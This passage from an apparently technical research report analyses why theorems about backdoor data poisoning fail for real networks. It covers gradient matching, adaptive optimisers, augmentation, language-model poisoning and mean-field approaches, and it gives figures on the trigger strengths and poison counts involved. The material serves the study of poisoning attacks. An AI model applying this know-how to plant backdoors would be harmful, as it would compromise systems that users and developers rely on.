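The inner problem is the victim's training run, and the outer problem is the attacker's choice of perturbations δ. How a change in one pixel affects the attack depends on how it changes the trained weights θ(δ), and working that out means differentiating through every training step. For a linear model with a penalty on large weights, the inner problem has a single solution, and calculus gives its derivative. For a deep network, the inner problem has many solutions, so θ(δ) also depends on the starting weights and the order of the batches.

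Approximating the nested problem directly takes a lot of computation. Geiping and colleagues estimate that the earlier method in *MetaPoison* took as much computation as 8,893 epochs of ordinary training. Gradient matching avoids most of this computation by holding θ fixed at the weights of one trained network.

### What a proof of gradient matching would need

Geiping and colleagues support their method with a classical theorem on descent algorithms. The idea fits into a short calculation, given here in this report's notation. Let g be the gradient of the training loss, a the gradient of the attack loss, and M a bound on the attack loss's curvature. A training step of size η then lowers the attack loss if

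$$\eta<\frac{2\,\lVert a\rVert}{M\,\lVert g\rVert}\,\cos(g,a).$$

For the theorem to apply, the cosine has to be positive at every set of weights that the victim's training passes through, and the theorem does not show that the poisons meet this condition. Geiping and colleagues say that matching the gradients exactly throughout training is infeasible because the gradients' sizes change too much, so they align only the directions, at one fixed set of weights. The inequality also involves the gradient of the whole training set, but the attacker aligns only the gradient of the poisons. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the other 99.9% of samples could turn the total gradient away from the direction the attacker needs.

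Souri and colleagues found signs of this gap in perturbations computed on a network trained only on clean data. These can overfit to that network, whereas the victim trains on poisoned data. Retraining the attacker's network on the poisoned images several times while computing the perturbations often raised the attack's success rate by more than 20%.

Proving that the poisons transfer to an unknown network is even harder. Two networks with different architectures have different weights, so their gradients cannot be compared directly, and they share only the images. A proof would have to show that both networks learn features that respond to the perturbations in the same way. Li and Liu do not need this step because their data model specifies the class features and the trigger in advance. Souri and colleagues report that their attack also works when the attacker does not know the victim's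 architecture. Computing the poisons on several networks at once made them transfer better to new starting weights. This suggests that networks share some of these features, but nobody has yet turned it into an assumption precise enough for a theorem.

### Where the proof breaks for ordinary networks

Changing the labels departs from the setting of the 2024 proof, and so do the following complications, each of which blocks a particular step of the proof. The reasoning is this report's own unless a source is named.

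**Overlapping features.** The proof splits each update into separate equations for the class features, the trigger and the noise. If the trigger overlaps with a class feature, clean samples also change the trigger response, so the equations can no longer be separated. The overlap also makes it harder to say what counts as a backdoor. In the model of Seddik and Seddik, a classifier trained only on clean data already assigns triggered inputs to the target class at a rate of Φ(−S + cA), where S and A are the strengths of the class signal and the trigger, as before, and c is the cosine between the trigger and the direction towards the target class. With S = 1.5, A = 5 and c = 0.5, the rate is 84%. Seddik and Seddik do not count this as a backdoor and assume c = 0 for their scaling laws.

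Li and Liu train only the first layer, which receives the same trigger αv at every step. In a deep network, a later layer receives the earlier layers' representation of the trigger, which changes during training. The growth rate of the trigger response then depends on a trigger strength that varies over time. Shafahi and colleagues' experiment with trainable layers shows that such changes can determine whether an attack works.

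**Small batches.** Poisons push the trigger response upwards in whichever batch they appear, so variation in their number between batches mostly affects when the response grows. Noise in the other samples is a bigger problem for the proof, because it overlaps slightly with v and pushes the response up or down at random. With the full training set, the proof has to bound one fixed sum of these pushes, but with small batches it would have to bound their accumulated effect over many steps while the response is still tiny. Random changes during those steps have lasting effects because growth depends on the square of the response.

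The theorem's comparison of learning times does not hold for Adam, an adaptive optimiser. Suppose that some weights get a gradient only from poisons, as with a trigger patch in an otherwise dark corner, and that a share s of the batches contains a poison. The average gradient of those weights is then proportional to s, and its root-mean-square size to √s. Adam divides the average by the root-mean-square size, so the weights move at about √s times the speed they would have if every batch contained a poison. At a batch size of 128 and a poisoning rate of 0.01%, √s is about 11%. At low poisoning rates, cutting the number of poisons a hundredfold slows the learning of the trigger about tenfold with Adam, compared with a hundredfold in plain gradient descent.

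**Data augmentation.** The proof assumes that every poison contains the same vector v. Moving the trigger to another patch doesn't matter, because each channel is applied to every patch, but mirroring the trigger produces a different vector. If random flips mirror half of the copies and the two versions do not overlap, each version is reinforced by half as many copies, and α has to be about 1.26 times as large for the network to learn the trigger equally fast. Crops can remove the trigger. Augmentation also changes how fast the network learns the classes, so overall it can help or hurt the attack. Turner and colleagues found that it helped when the trigger survived augmentation, while Connor and Emanuele cite experiments in which it greatly reduced attack success.

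During training, a language model learns a list of numbers to represent each token, so a trigger string has no fixed direction v or strength α to insert into the theorem. A poisoned document also has a residual for every token the model has to predict, whereas an image has a residual for only one label. How strongly the trigger affects a later token depends on the attention layers, which determine what earlier text each prediction uses, and these layers are also being trained. The setting in which Souly and colleagues found a near-constant number of poisons therefore meets none of the 2024 theorem's conditions.

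### High-dimensional equations for stochastic gradient descent

A model with millions of weights is too complicated to follow weight by weight, but a few summary numbers may be enough. For a linear classifier in the setting of Flynn and colleagues, these could be the weights' alignment with the class feature, their alignment with the trigger, and measures of their random part. In high dimensions, random fluctuations in these numbers largely cancel, and the numbers follow deterministic equations during training.

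The theory of Flynn and colleagues does not describe how learning changes over the course of training. This approach would add that, including the effect of small batches. It could show when the trigger alignment overtakes the class alignment, and whether the success of a clean-label attack rises and then falls. Flynn and colleagues mention the equations only as a complementary line of work.

The usual versions of these equations use each sample once, so they cannot describe a network that memorises its poisons over many passes through the data. They also let the amount of data grow without limit. If the number of poisons stays at 250, their share of the data goes to zero, and they drop out of the equations unless the trigger gets stronger as the data grows.

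### Dynamical mean-field theory

Dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics, describes one typical neuron under the average influence of all the others. For very wide networks, it gives equations for how the tangent kernel changes during training, even with several layers and in the feature-learning regime. It could therefore track how strongly a training step on a poisoned image affects the output on a triggered test image, which lazy theories hold fixed. Separate equations for clean and poisoned samples would also give the two loss curves that experimenters measure.

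These equations generally involve the whole history of training, and researchers usually have to solve them numerically. A numerical solution can show that a network learns the trigger first in a particular case, but it does not give a condition such as α³ ≫ n/(mK). Rare poisons are again difficult to analyze because they contribute little to an average over the training set. A theory of infinitely wide networks also does not determine how wide a real network must be before a detector formed by a few neurons, such as those Gu and colleagues observed, behaves like the average.

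### One-step feature learning

Another approach trains the first layer with a single large gradient step, then freezes it and fits the output weights. Much of the mathematics of fixed features still applies, but the features now contain information about the data. Seddik and Seddik call their quadratic neuron the poisoning analogue of such models, although they choose the feature direction u by hand and take no gradient step.

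Their results show how closely a learned direction u must align with the trigger. When the alignment is partial, the trigger acts through both the squared feature and the linear part of the classifier. The squared feature dominates once the overlap between u and the trigger exceeds about π^(1/4) of its maximum, where π is the poisoned share of the source class. At π = 1%, this threshold is 32% of the maximum. A random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically reaches about 1.8%.

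Seddik and Seddik do not calculate whether one step can close this gap, so the estimate here is the report's own. It assumes inputs with equal noise in all directions, a random u, and a step large enough to make the starting value negligible. The two clean classes have opposite labels and the same average square, so their contributions to the step cancel and only the poisons' contribution remains. That contribution magnifies the part of u along the trigger by 1 + A²/2 relative to most other directions. With A = 6, the factor is 19, which raises the overlap from 1.8% to roughly 32%, so a single step on unlimited data would be just about enough.

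On 50,000 images, the step would point in an essentially random direction, because the clean samples cancel only on average. The remaining random error has a length of about √(d/n) = 0.25, while the poisons' entire contribution has a length of about 0.01. Reducing the error to that size would take about 30 million images. Real networks learn triggers from far less data, so they must build their detectors over many steps or from simpler patterns than this one.

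The trigger contributes equally to this first step for clean-label and dirty-label poisons, since all residuals start equal in size. A one-step theory would therefore predict a similar detector in both cases, which could differ only in the fit of the output weights. Such a theory could not show whether a clean-label backdoor forms and later fades. Seddik and Seddik leave trained feature directions, finite training sets and a hidden layer with a general activation to future work.
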